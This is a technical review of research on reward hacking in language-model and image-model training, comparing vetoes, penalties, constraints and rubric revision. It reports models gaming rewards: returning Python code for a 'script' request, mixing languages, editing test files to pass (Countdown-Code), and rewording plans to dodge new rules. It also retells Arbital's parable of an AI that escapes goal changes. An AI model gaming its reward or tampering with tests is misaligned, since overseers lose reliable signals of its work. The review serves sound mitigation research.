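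### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost of every response to be at most zero. They settled for a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. With a limit of −3, nine responses at −5 can offset one at +15. The policy can even offset a harmful answer by lowering the cost of answers that are already harmless, which benefits nobody. A limit on the share of unsafe responses would remove that incentive.

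Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, but they acknowledge that their own training objective also limits an average. They penalise individual responses only after training. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest value of R − w · max(0, C − d), where R is the reward, C is the cost model's score, d is the limit on that score and w is the weight of the penalty. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough weight prevents the system from picking one that scores far above it. With 10 candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the same procedure used Safe RLHF's policy. The drawback is that the model has to generate 10 responses for every one it delivers.

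*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two remedies that change the training constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. This protects against underestimating harm from a limited sample, but if the guarantee concerns an average, safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. A constraint of this kind can require the policy to exceed each level of harm no more often than a reference model does. One response of ten at +15 would then break the constraint if the reference model never scored that high, however safe the other nine were.

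### Constraints against weights in RLHF

Both direct comparisons with fixed weights favour constraints, but they date from 2023, and one used GPT-2 and the other a 7-billion-parameter model. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the weights about as carefully as the targets, but measured quality only with automatic metrics. Dai and colleagues used measures closer to what users care about, but tried only two weights in the useful range. The later work on fixed penalties and convergence also used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so these studies provide little evidence about how the methods compare on the much larger models now in use.

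The evidence for having a limit is stronger than the evidence for learning the multiplier. Pandit and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed penalty might enforce a limit as well as a learned multiplier does, though their unclear settings weaken that evidence. None of these experiments put a limit on length, repetition or format. Moskovitz and colleagues suggested using constraints to prevent collapsed outputs, but left testing this to future work.

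## Vetoes against added penalties in image and text generation

A limit on an average lets good outputs offset bad ones. A veto on each output prevents this. Two 2026 studies, one on images and one on text, tested the same guards both as vetoes and as extra terms in a sum.

### An image generator that added gibberish

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from real users. Each image received three scores:

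- **Preference:** a reward model's prediction of how much people would like the image. The researchers tried two reward models in separate runs. They fitted one to about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of competing models. The other was PickScore, which is public.
- **Faithfulness:** the share of requested details that a judge model found in the image.
- **Constraint:** the share of restrictions that the image respected, such as a plain background. This score counted only for prompts that called for strict adherence, since an unrequested flower does no harm in a loosely worded scene.

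They normalised each score separately, as GDPO does, and added the results with equal weights. They then examined 205 failures of the best resulting model and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text that nobody had asked for, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration.

The team built a detector for each fault. To detect text, a judge model answers a yes-or-no question about the image. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the judge compares the image with the untrained model's image for the same prompt. A language model selected in advance which prompts each detector should apply to.

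### Why avoiding a fault earns nothing

Let z be an image's normalised preference score, so that 0 is the average for the training batch. Let v be 1 if a detector that applies to the prompt finds a fault, and 0 otherwise. The veto replaces z with

z − v · max(z, 0)

A fault therefore cancels a positive preference score and leaves a negative one unchanged. In the added version, an image earns extra reward for having no fault. The table compares the two versions for an attractive image and a dull one, assuming the added term is worth 1 point.

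| Image | Preference score | Veto: no fault | Veto: fault | Added term: no fault | Added term: fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Dull | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the veto, removing the fault from the dull image does not raise its reward, and removing it from the attractive image only restores the 1.2 points that people's preferences justify. The added term adds a point in both cases. The policy could get that point by leaving out every sign and label, including those the scene needs. Subtracting a point for each fault would have the same effect, because training compares each image with others for the same prompt.

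Rubrics often have this problem too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard formula in which an output earns a criterion's weight by avoiding a listed fault. If a rubric lists one desired property with weight 3 and one fault with weight 1, an empty response avoids the fault and scores 0.25.

The veto in the image study is mild. An image with garbled text keeps its faithfulness and constraint scores. If every image for a prompt has a below-average preference score, the detectors have no effect on that prompt.

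### The veto beat the added term but not the unguarded model

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model's images with the untrained model's on 1,000 other prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good.

| Guard | Win rate, Arena reward model | Win rate, PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Added term | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| Veto only where the fault matters | 0.635 | 0.571 |

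The veto did much better than the added term with both reward models. It also had higher win rates when GPT-5.4 was used as a second judge, at 0.567 against 0.473 with the Arena reward model and 0.585 against 0.411 with PickScore. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, the veto won 0.563 of comparisons and the added term won 0.467.

However, the model with the veto did not beat the unguarded one. The experiment is therefore evidence that this guard does less harm as a veto than as an added penalty, but not that it improved the images overall. The guard's direct effect on faults is also uncertain, because Ban and colleagues report win rates rather than how often each fault occurred. Clean text accounted for 9 percent of the guarded model's wins and 3 percent of the unguarded model's, which suggests that the text detector worked. There is no similar evidence for the photorealism detector,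 since style was a particular strength of the unguarded model.

The guarded model was still useful when its weights were averaged with the unguarded model's, which raised the win rate to 0.660 with the Arena reward model and 0.626 with PickScore. Averaging two checkpoints from the guarded run gave only 0.644 and 0.561. In live votes on Arena, the averaged model was rated 1,202, the unguarded one 1,190 and the untrained one 1,133. The margin of error is about 13 points, so there is evidence in the votes that training helped, but not that the guard did.

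Each result comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the win rates would vary between runs. The researchers also fixed the weight of the added term at 1 without tuning it, and this weight may have been far too high. If they normalised the term like the other scores and 5 percent of images had a fault, a faulty image would score −4.4 on this term and a clean one +0.2. Few preference scores are large enough to offset that difference. A smaller weight might have closed much of the gap with the veto.

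### How a reference answer exposes an exploit

The image team added its guards between training runs, after looking at the failures. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) automated this step and repeated it throughout training. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 9,000 prompts, each with its own rubric, and the basic reward was the share of criteria that a response met. GPT-4.1 wrote a reference answer to each prompt, and the researchers kept only the answers that two other models accepted. People checked 200 of these, and 199 passed.

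For each prompt in a training step, the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses, and a judge model scores them against the rubric.
2. The judge compares the highest-scoring response with the reference answer. For each criterion that the response meets, it checks whether the response does so in substance or through a loophole.
3. If the judge finds a loophole, it rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit.
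4. If it finds none, it looks for the largest difference in quality between the two answers and sharpens the rubric to capture it.

The method examines the highest-scoring response because training reinforces it most strongly, and because a successful exploit is likely to appear there.

In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code, which met the criterion as worded. The reference answer was a broadcast commentary, and comparing the two showed which kind of script the user meant. The judge then added a criterion that required a sports broadcast or announcement, not a program. In another example, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols. The reference was entirely in Arabic, and the judge added a criterion against switching languages.

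These guards are much narrower than a general length or language penalty, because each applies to a single prompt. They also act slowly, because a revised rubric doesn't affect training until its prompt returns, which happens about every 94 steps. In a 300-step run, a new criterion therefore influences only a few updates.

### Veto against averaging in text

Li and colleagues give the criteria against exploits a veto. A response that breaks any of them scores 0, and any other response scores the share of all criteria it meets. Suppose the script prompt has five equally weighted criteria, including the new one against exploits. Without the veto, Python code that meets only the other four scores 0.8, and a genuine broadcast script that misses two of those four scores 0.6. With the veto, the code scores 0 and the broadcast script still scores 0.6.

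The researchers compared several versions of the method on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. InfoBench tests how well a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard uses difficult open-ended prompts.

| Training | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rubric with two general guards | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Criteria against exploits, averaged | 80.8 | 3.4 |
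| Criteria against exploits, with a veto | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| The same veto, without reference answers | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Full method, including sharper quality criteria | 83.9 | 10.7 |

The veto beat averaging by about 2 points on both tests. When new criteria only counted toward the average, the model scored slightly lower on InfoBench than it did with the fixed rubric. But the veto beat two general guards by less than a point on InfoBench, and the general guards scored slightly higher than the veto on FollowBench, a third test.

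Li and colleagues tracked how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to the reference answers. With the fixed rubric, this rate peaked around step 100. The general guards helped until about step 220, and then the rate began to fall. They attribute the decline to exploits that emerged late in training, which criteria written in advance could not suppress.

Over three runs, the full method's win rate against the references rose from 24 percent at step 100 to 45 percent at step 300, and it was still improving at that point. A version with only the criteria against exploits finished 23 points below the full method, so the guards alone do not explain this gain. A version with only the sharper quality criteria improved quickly but declined after about step 200. The sharper criteria seem to have raised the quality of the responses, while the guards helped prevent a later decline.

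Averaging fails because a response can make up for a serious fault by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates this effect in a model that answers medical questions. Training on a weighted sum raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers recovered a third of the loss by grouping the training criteria, with their wording unchanged, and giving credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it.

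They also added failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit if the response, for example, delays urgent care. Before training, they checked the incentives by inserting a needless high-risk medical test into the untrained model's answers. The weighted sum rose by 0.3 points, but the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8. After training with this reward, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, higher than with the weighted sum but far below the untrained model's score.

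### Rewriting faulty criteria or adding new ones

When training reveals a loophole, a designer can repair the faulty criterion or leave it in place and add another. Li and colleagues argue that when a method only adds criteria, the faulty ones continue to influence the reward and the rubric keeps growing, which makes the judge less accurate and creates conflicts between criteria. In the script example, adding a criterion leaves the question "Is it a script?" in the rubric, so Python code still earns credit. Rewriting the question removes that credit.

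This argument is stronger for averaging than for vetoes. If the new criterion has a veto, Python code scores 0 and the credit from the old criterion doesn't matter. In both examples above, the judge added a criterion. The search for quality differences produced a clear case of rewriting. One rubric asked for detailed examples and specific studies on how music affects plants, but the policy could pass without naming any study. The judge revised the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments, which improved the description of the task rather than adding a guard.

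Rewriting also carries a risk. When the judge turns an exploited criterion into a guard, an ordinary part of the rubric becomes a veto, so a response that falls short on it without exploiting it loses its whole reward.

*CARE* does not compare rewriting criteria with adding them while holding everything else constant. Its closest comparison is with Online Rubrics, an earlier method that only adds criteria and scored 79.0 on InfoBench and 3.2 on Arena-Hard. But Online Rubrics also lacks reference answers, which could explain its lower scores. *RARE* (2026) tests revision in general more cleanly, using a model that writes video scripts. The researchers continued training from the same checkpoint with either the original or the revised rubric, and the model trained with the revised rubric did better over the next 20 steps. This result supports updating a rubric during training, but it doesn't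 separate the effect of rewriting criteria from that of adding them.

*AMARIS* (2026) gives its rubric editor more options, including merging, splitting, reweighting and deleting criteria. It also protects a core set of criteria from any change, to keep the policy from drifting too far. Deleting criteria could stop guards from piling up, but the editor could also delete a guard that still works.

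### Why a veto amplifies a mistaken detector

Suppose a good response should score 0.9, but the judge wrongly finds that it breaks a guard. If the guard is one of ten equally weighted criteria, the mistake lowers the score by 0.1. If the guard is a veto, the mistake lowers the score to 0, and training treats one of the best responses in the group as one of the worst. The chance of such a mistake grows as designers add vetoes. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 2 percent of good responses, and their errors are independent, about 18 percent of good responses will score 0.

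In the image study, applying the vetoes to every prompt rather than selectively lowered the win rate with the Arena reward model from 0.635 to 0.559. The text detector was active on every prompt in both versions, so the difference comes from the photorealism detector, which penalised photographic images even when the user wanted a photograph. With PickScore, the two versions were almost equal when Gemini was the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the selective version did better here too.

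Unreliable detection also hurt results in *CARE*. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed the judge's decisions about exploits, and both agreed with 95.2 percent of them. When the judge had no reference answers, both agreed with only 65.3 percent. People who reviewed 200 cases found a similar drop, from 99.1 to 67.1 percent. Training with the less reliable vetoes reduced the InfoBench score to 77.4, 3.8 points below the fixed rubric with no added guards. The same model still scored higher than the fixed rubric on Arena-Hard.

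A veto is no better than a penalty at catching faults that the detector misses. A response that evades detection keeps its entire reward, so the policy may have a stronger incentive to find gaps in the detector.

### Why hard vetoes did worse in driving

The driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* is compatible with the results of the image study and *CARE*. Hard vetoes outscored three of the four weighted sums, which use fixed penalties, but did much worse than learned multipliers, which adapt. Neither the image study nor *CARE* tested multipliers.

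Vetoes may work badly when the starting model often breaks the guard, which could explain why they failed to improve the driving model. None of these studies tested this hypothesis. Before training, the driving model left the permitted area in 21 percent of the real test scenes, and the model learns nothing from a scene if every sampled path breaks a rule.

The hypothesis requires failures to cluster in particular scenes, such as a bend that the model almost always misjudges. A high average rate of violations is not enough, because if each of 16 paths had an independent 21 percent chance of leaving the road, all 16 would leave it in about one scene in 70 billion. Clustering is plausible, but the published averages can't confirm it.

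There is also evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs that choose the best set of items under strict rules. The main reward was 0 if the chosen set broke any rule. The untrained model often broke the rules, and even the best of 64 attempts did so on 14 percent of the test problems. Yet the trained model's programs obeyed the rules on 97.8 percent of problems. A softer version of the veto failed.

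The difference may depend on how much reward remains after a violation. The veto used by Massoudi and colleagues covered 70 percent of the reward's weight. The other 30 percent depended on the format and on checks on the code, so a nearly working program could still score higher than a useless one. The veto in the image study likewise left two of the three scores intact, whereas a driving path that broke one rule lost its entire reward. *CARE* also cancels the whole reward, but it adds vetoes only to prompts where the judge has found an exploit. Researchers could separate these explanations by training models that start with different violation rates, using both a full veto and one that leaves part of the reward in place.

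## The argument that patches hide a wrong reward

Critics of guard terms argue that penalising an exploit without fixing the reward that encouraged it only replaces it with another. If the reward favours a behaviour and a penalty excludes it, further training will find the most similar behaviour that the penalty misses. This is usually called the "nearest unblocked strategy", after an article of that title on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment.

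### Blocking one plan at a time

The article imagines a very capable AI system whose goal is human happiness, defined as a state of the brain.

1. At first the system does useful things, such as telling jokes and taking out the rubbish.
2. Its designers make it more capable, and its plans now include giving people heroin. The designers notice in time and subtract 100 points for doing so.
3. The best remaining plan is to use cocaine. The designers penalise all the prohibited drugs, and the best plan becomes inventing a drug that isn't on the list.
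4. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people. The system plans to build a machine that does it instead, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each plan leads to another penalty.
5. The system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes capable enough to stop anyone from changing its goal. It then finds a plan that no penalty covers, which is to alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

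A repetition guard could fail in a similar way. Yeo and colleagues penalized only exact repeats of 40 tokens, so a loop that changed one token in every 40 would have avoided the penalty and still received the cosine reward for longer wrong answers.

Arbital lists three conditions for the argument. First, the system must search for whatever best meets some criterion, so that blocking one option leads it to another. Second, there must be too many similar options for the designers to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can list every substitute for heroin. Third, the designers must be unable to define their goal exactly. A chess program doesn't need a growing list of penalties, because its designers can define a win. The argument also assumes that the system keeps improving while its flawed goal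 stays in place.

In a comment on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising one quantity minus an ad hoc penalty looks doomed, so he thought people were unlikely to build such a system. Yet developers routinely use guard terms, which have this form. They can work partly because language-model training is a much weaker search than the one in the story. It reinforces only outputs that the policy samples, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

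A list of guards that is adequate in a short, cautious training run could be useless in a more aggressive one. Suppose the starting model writes a good answer 100 times as often as a certain exploit, which no guard covers and which earns 3 points more than the good answer. With a KL strength β of 1, the best policy still writes about five good answers for every exploit. With β at 0.3, it writes about 220 exploits for every good answer.

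### Whether a model can learn the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system might generalise from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they add another patch, and the same happens with other colours. Instead of adding patches indefinitely, the designers could train the robot to infer from them that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong left open whether a manageable number of patches could convey most of what people want, and whether the system might learn to manipulate its designers instead.

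*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its solution in one program file, and a second file contains the test, but the model can cheat by editing the test or changing the problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from about 15,600 examples, 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning with no penalty, it cheated 96 percent of the time. When the researchers took away part of the reward for cheating, the rate stayed below 20 percent.

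The penalty also reduced a kind of cheating it did not cover. On HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, the model could cheat by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its code. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated was 38 percent without a penalty and 15 percent with the largest penalty. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 14 to 3 percent.

This is not yet evidence that the model learned a general rule against cheating. Before any of this training, it cheated in only 3 percent of passing HumanEval solutions. Training without a penalty taught it to cheat, so the penalty may have only prevented some of that learning. The penalty was also much broader than a ban on white vases, because it applied to every kind of tampering with the files.

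### A test of repeated patching

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with the later amendments removed. A policy writes a plan in ordinary language, and a simulator scores the outcome. After each round of training, a program writes a new rule against each successful exploit and adds it to the policy's prompt. Any plan that breaks one of these rules earns nothing.

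Training ran for 100 rounds in five of the systems. The highest scores mostly came early, but the policy kept finding new loopholes until the end. Later plans often reused an earlier exploit, worded to comply with the new rules. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rules that addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

They also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Higher factors delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many of the known loopholes the policy found. This would make sense if the penalties did not cover those loopholes, since increasing a penalty's weight does not change which behaviour it applies to.

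The experimental setup favoured exploitation because the researchers chose regulations with known loopholes and the reward included a bonus for beating the best score so far, which encourages new exploits. Later plans that kept an old exploit often scored low, so the added rules may have made exploitation less rewarding without ending it.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

The theoretical case begins with Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total under the true reward and J̃(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ for which

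J̃(π₁) > J̃(π₂) but J(π₁) < J(π₂)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward. Two policies may still have equal proxy rewards but different true rewards.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the robot's owner. The table compares two proxies, one that rewards cleaning only the attic and one that also rewards cleaning the bedroom. The last row adds a plan that involves chance.

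| Plan | Proxy: attic | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic with 10% probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks the first plan above the second. Adding a term for the bedroom fixes this if the robot has to choose a definite set of rooms. The fix fails once the robot can act at random, because the two-room proxy ranks a 10 percent chance of cleaning the attic above a clean kitchen. The clean kitchen is worth ten times as much to the owner.

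Wrong weights can cause the same problem even when the proxy includes every room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy that gives one point for each room ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above the kitchen, worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that random policies cause this problem in general. If a designer allows all small changes to a policy's action probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even if the designer considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs and training changes them gradually,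 so it is more like the robot that acts at random than the one with a short list of plans.

Under the theorem, adding a guard term makes a reward unhackable only if the new total ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does. This is a very high standard, but a reward redesigned from scratch has to meet it too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer redesign to patching.

The definition also doesn't predict what training will find, because it counts any pair of policies that the reward ranks in the wrong order, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, in which reward hacking means ending up with less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a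 guard succeeds if the best policy under the patched reward earns at least as much true reward as the base policy.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of the goal. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only J of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

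Their main theorem is that the true value eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. The result holds for any incomplete proxy, so adding a guard for one more attribute avoids it only if that attribute was the last one missing.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, optimisation raises each to 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. Adding diversity to the proxy raises the total to 17.3, and including all four raises it to 20. Each new term helps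 here because an omitted attribute can fall no lower than zero. If attributes could fall without limit, a proxy with three of the four could end as badly as one with two.

Language-model training usually has some limits of this kind. Responses have a maximum length, and developers stop training after a certain number of steps. An omission can still do serious damage within those limits, but the theorem about unlimited optimisation doesn't show how much.

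In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also argue for revising a reward repeatedly. In their model, the designers choose a new proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most then. They prove that every round improves the true value, up to the point where the most important attributes matter equally. The proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. A designer who adds a length penalty after noticing padding is doing something similar, but the proof depends on replacing terms as priorities change, so it doesn't cover a designer who only adds them.

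An added term can correct a reward completely. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction. The correction may be simple even if the whole reward is not, because a few wrongly rewarded actions can ruin a policy. Their method trains a policy, collects people's preferences between its attempts and those of a reference policy, learns a correction from these preferences, and trains again on the corrected reward. On a set of benchmarks for reward hacking, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer comparisons. However, the preferences in these tests were simulated from the true reward, and real people may judge less consistently.

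### Three ways to hide a fault

A patch can hide a wrong reward by removing a symptom and leaving its cause in place. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that corrections for known faults such as length bias typically require advance knowledge of the fault, or repair it once without checking for exploitation later in training. The repetition penalty used by Yeo and colleagues removed a symptom but left its cause, since longer wrong answers still earned more. The remaining incentive does little harm unless it also encourages behaviour that the guard doesn't cover.

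The designer may also fit the reward too closely to one algorithm or test. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, who each spent an hour on a small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward value for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

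The researchers then calculated the best policy for each participant's final reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both. Under that reward, the best policy was to stay by the water and keep drinking without eating.

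Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted, meaning that under at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than the one they submitted. One of them rejected a reward that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode under one algorithm and submitted another that kept it fed for less than one. The researchers also ranked 5,196 rewards by performance, then changed the algorithm's discount factor or learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings before and after were barely correlated (0.04 to 0.12).

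The overfitting test is lenient because it compares each final reward with several others under three algorithms, so some would lose by chance. The failures in the harder layout are more serious because they come from the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Most participants ranked the four states by how good each seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. Booth and colleagues studied whole rewards on one simple task, but a designer who tunes a guard until a single training run looks right could make the same mistake. This could happen with GRPO, whose rescaling can change the effect of a length penalty when the mix of easy and hard prompts changes.

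Penalising detected misbehaviour can make the remaining misbehaviour harder to see. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that such penalties can work even when monitoring is imperfect.

### What can be said for patches

Some guards add requirements that were missing from the reward, such as readable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. Mixing languages brought that model little or no extra reward, so blocking it created little incentive to find a substitute. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies when the reward favours the unwanted behaviour. The judge in *How2Everything* favoured wordy instructions, but even there a length guard was enough.

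The need for a patch is also only weak evidence that a reward was wrong from the start. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward designers to people who draft contracts, because neither can turn every intention into workable terms. Wang and colleagues call ad hoc patches insufficient, but they also note that a sound argument and a fabricated one can get the same single score. On that account, a guard restores one distinction that the score lost. A different single score might restore others, but it would lose some too.

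A named penalty is also easier to inspect than a bias inside a reward model. A designer can read its formula, record how much it subtracts from each output's reward and repeat the training without it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, named penalties also worked better than retraining the reward model, which did not prevent reward hacking. Penalties become harder to inspect as they accumulate, because the effect of each one can depend on the others. Ten penalties form 45 pairs, and few projects could test them all.

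## Penalties written during training: counselling and creative writing

Designers usually write guards by hand, a few at a time, between training runs. In the Dynalize method, a language model writes them during training and can keep adding to the list as new exploits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues describe the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* and test it on two tasks without checkable answers: replying to a client in counselling and writing a short story.

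A reward model fitted to human preferences still measures quality. The reward for each output is

(reward model's score) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the output triggers)

In one test conversation, a client says that prayer is all they can do. A policy trained without penalties opened its reply with "Okay, I hear you" and closed by asking whether the client wanted to talk about something else or keep going. Suppose the reward model gives this reply 1.6, and it triggers two active penalties, one for filler openings and one for offering a menu of options. Each penalty has a weight of 0.5, so the reward is 1.6 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. Training now favours a plainer reply that scores 1.1 and triggers no penalties. The training method subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the penalty weight doesn't cancel out as it can under standard GRPO.

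### How a penalty joins the list

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 outputs from the previous batch of 512. It also receives their reward model scores and the current list of penalties.
2. The proposer looks for bad habits in outputs that scored above their group's average, because training already discourages the rest. It needs evidence from at least two prompts.
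3. It describes the habit in a sentence or two that a judge can check on a single output. A second pass discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. At most one penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every training output against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

The proposer runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it. Unlike *CARE*, the method needs no reference answers and applies each penalty to every prompt. The proposer's instructions already list length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as typical exploits.

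### Results with and without penalties

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task. For counselling, the reward model came from psychologists' preferences. The benchmark, MindEval, simulates conversations with 50 patients, and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. For stories, the benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, scored out of 100.

| | Counselling, no penalties | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, no penalties | Stories, Dynalize |
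|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Late in training, the policies with penalties did better on both benchmarks than those without, although the reward model gave them lower scores. Both groups fell from their peak benchmark scores, but the policies with penalties lost only 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in writing, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 for those without. Some decline is expected by chance, because the highest of many noisy checkpoint scores is usually an overestimate.

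A designer could also have stopped the unguarded training at its best checkpoint. Late in training, Dynalize scored only 0.15 points higher than that checkpoint in counselling and 1.9 higher in writing. But finding the best checkpoint requires a trusted benchmark to show when quality peaks, and Dynalize does not use one during training.

About half of the late gain in counselling comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Dynalize scored 3.66 on this criterion, compared with 2.52 for the unguarded policy. The gains on the other four were between 0.19 and 0.35 points. This pattern makes sense because the penalties target formulaic writing, but it means the replies improved much more in style than in clinical accuracy.

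The model that proposed the penalties also played the patients and judged the conversations, so its scores might have favoured replies that avoided the habits it had proposed penalising. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models judge the same counselling conversations, and both scored Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. No clinicians rated the replies, which matters because the penalties overrule a reward model based on psychologists' judgement. Restating a client's words, for instance, is an ordinary counselling technique, and a language model decided how much was excessive.

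### What spread without penalties

When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered this opening, and then fell. In creative writing, almost every story from the policy trained without guard terms contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, regardless of the prompt.

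Opening a single reply with "Okay" does no harm, and the reward model scores each reply separately, so it cannot detect that most of the others open the same way. This helps to explain how the habit spread. The habits also appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the reward model does not score. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

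By the end of training, over 90 percent of the unguarded counselling replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had penalised. They averaged more than four each, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Avoiding the extra habits reduced the guarded policy's penalties by over a point and its reward model score by only 0.08 points.

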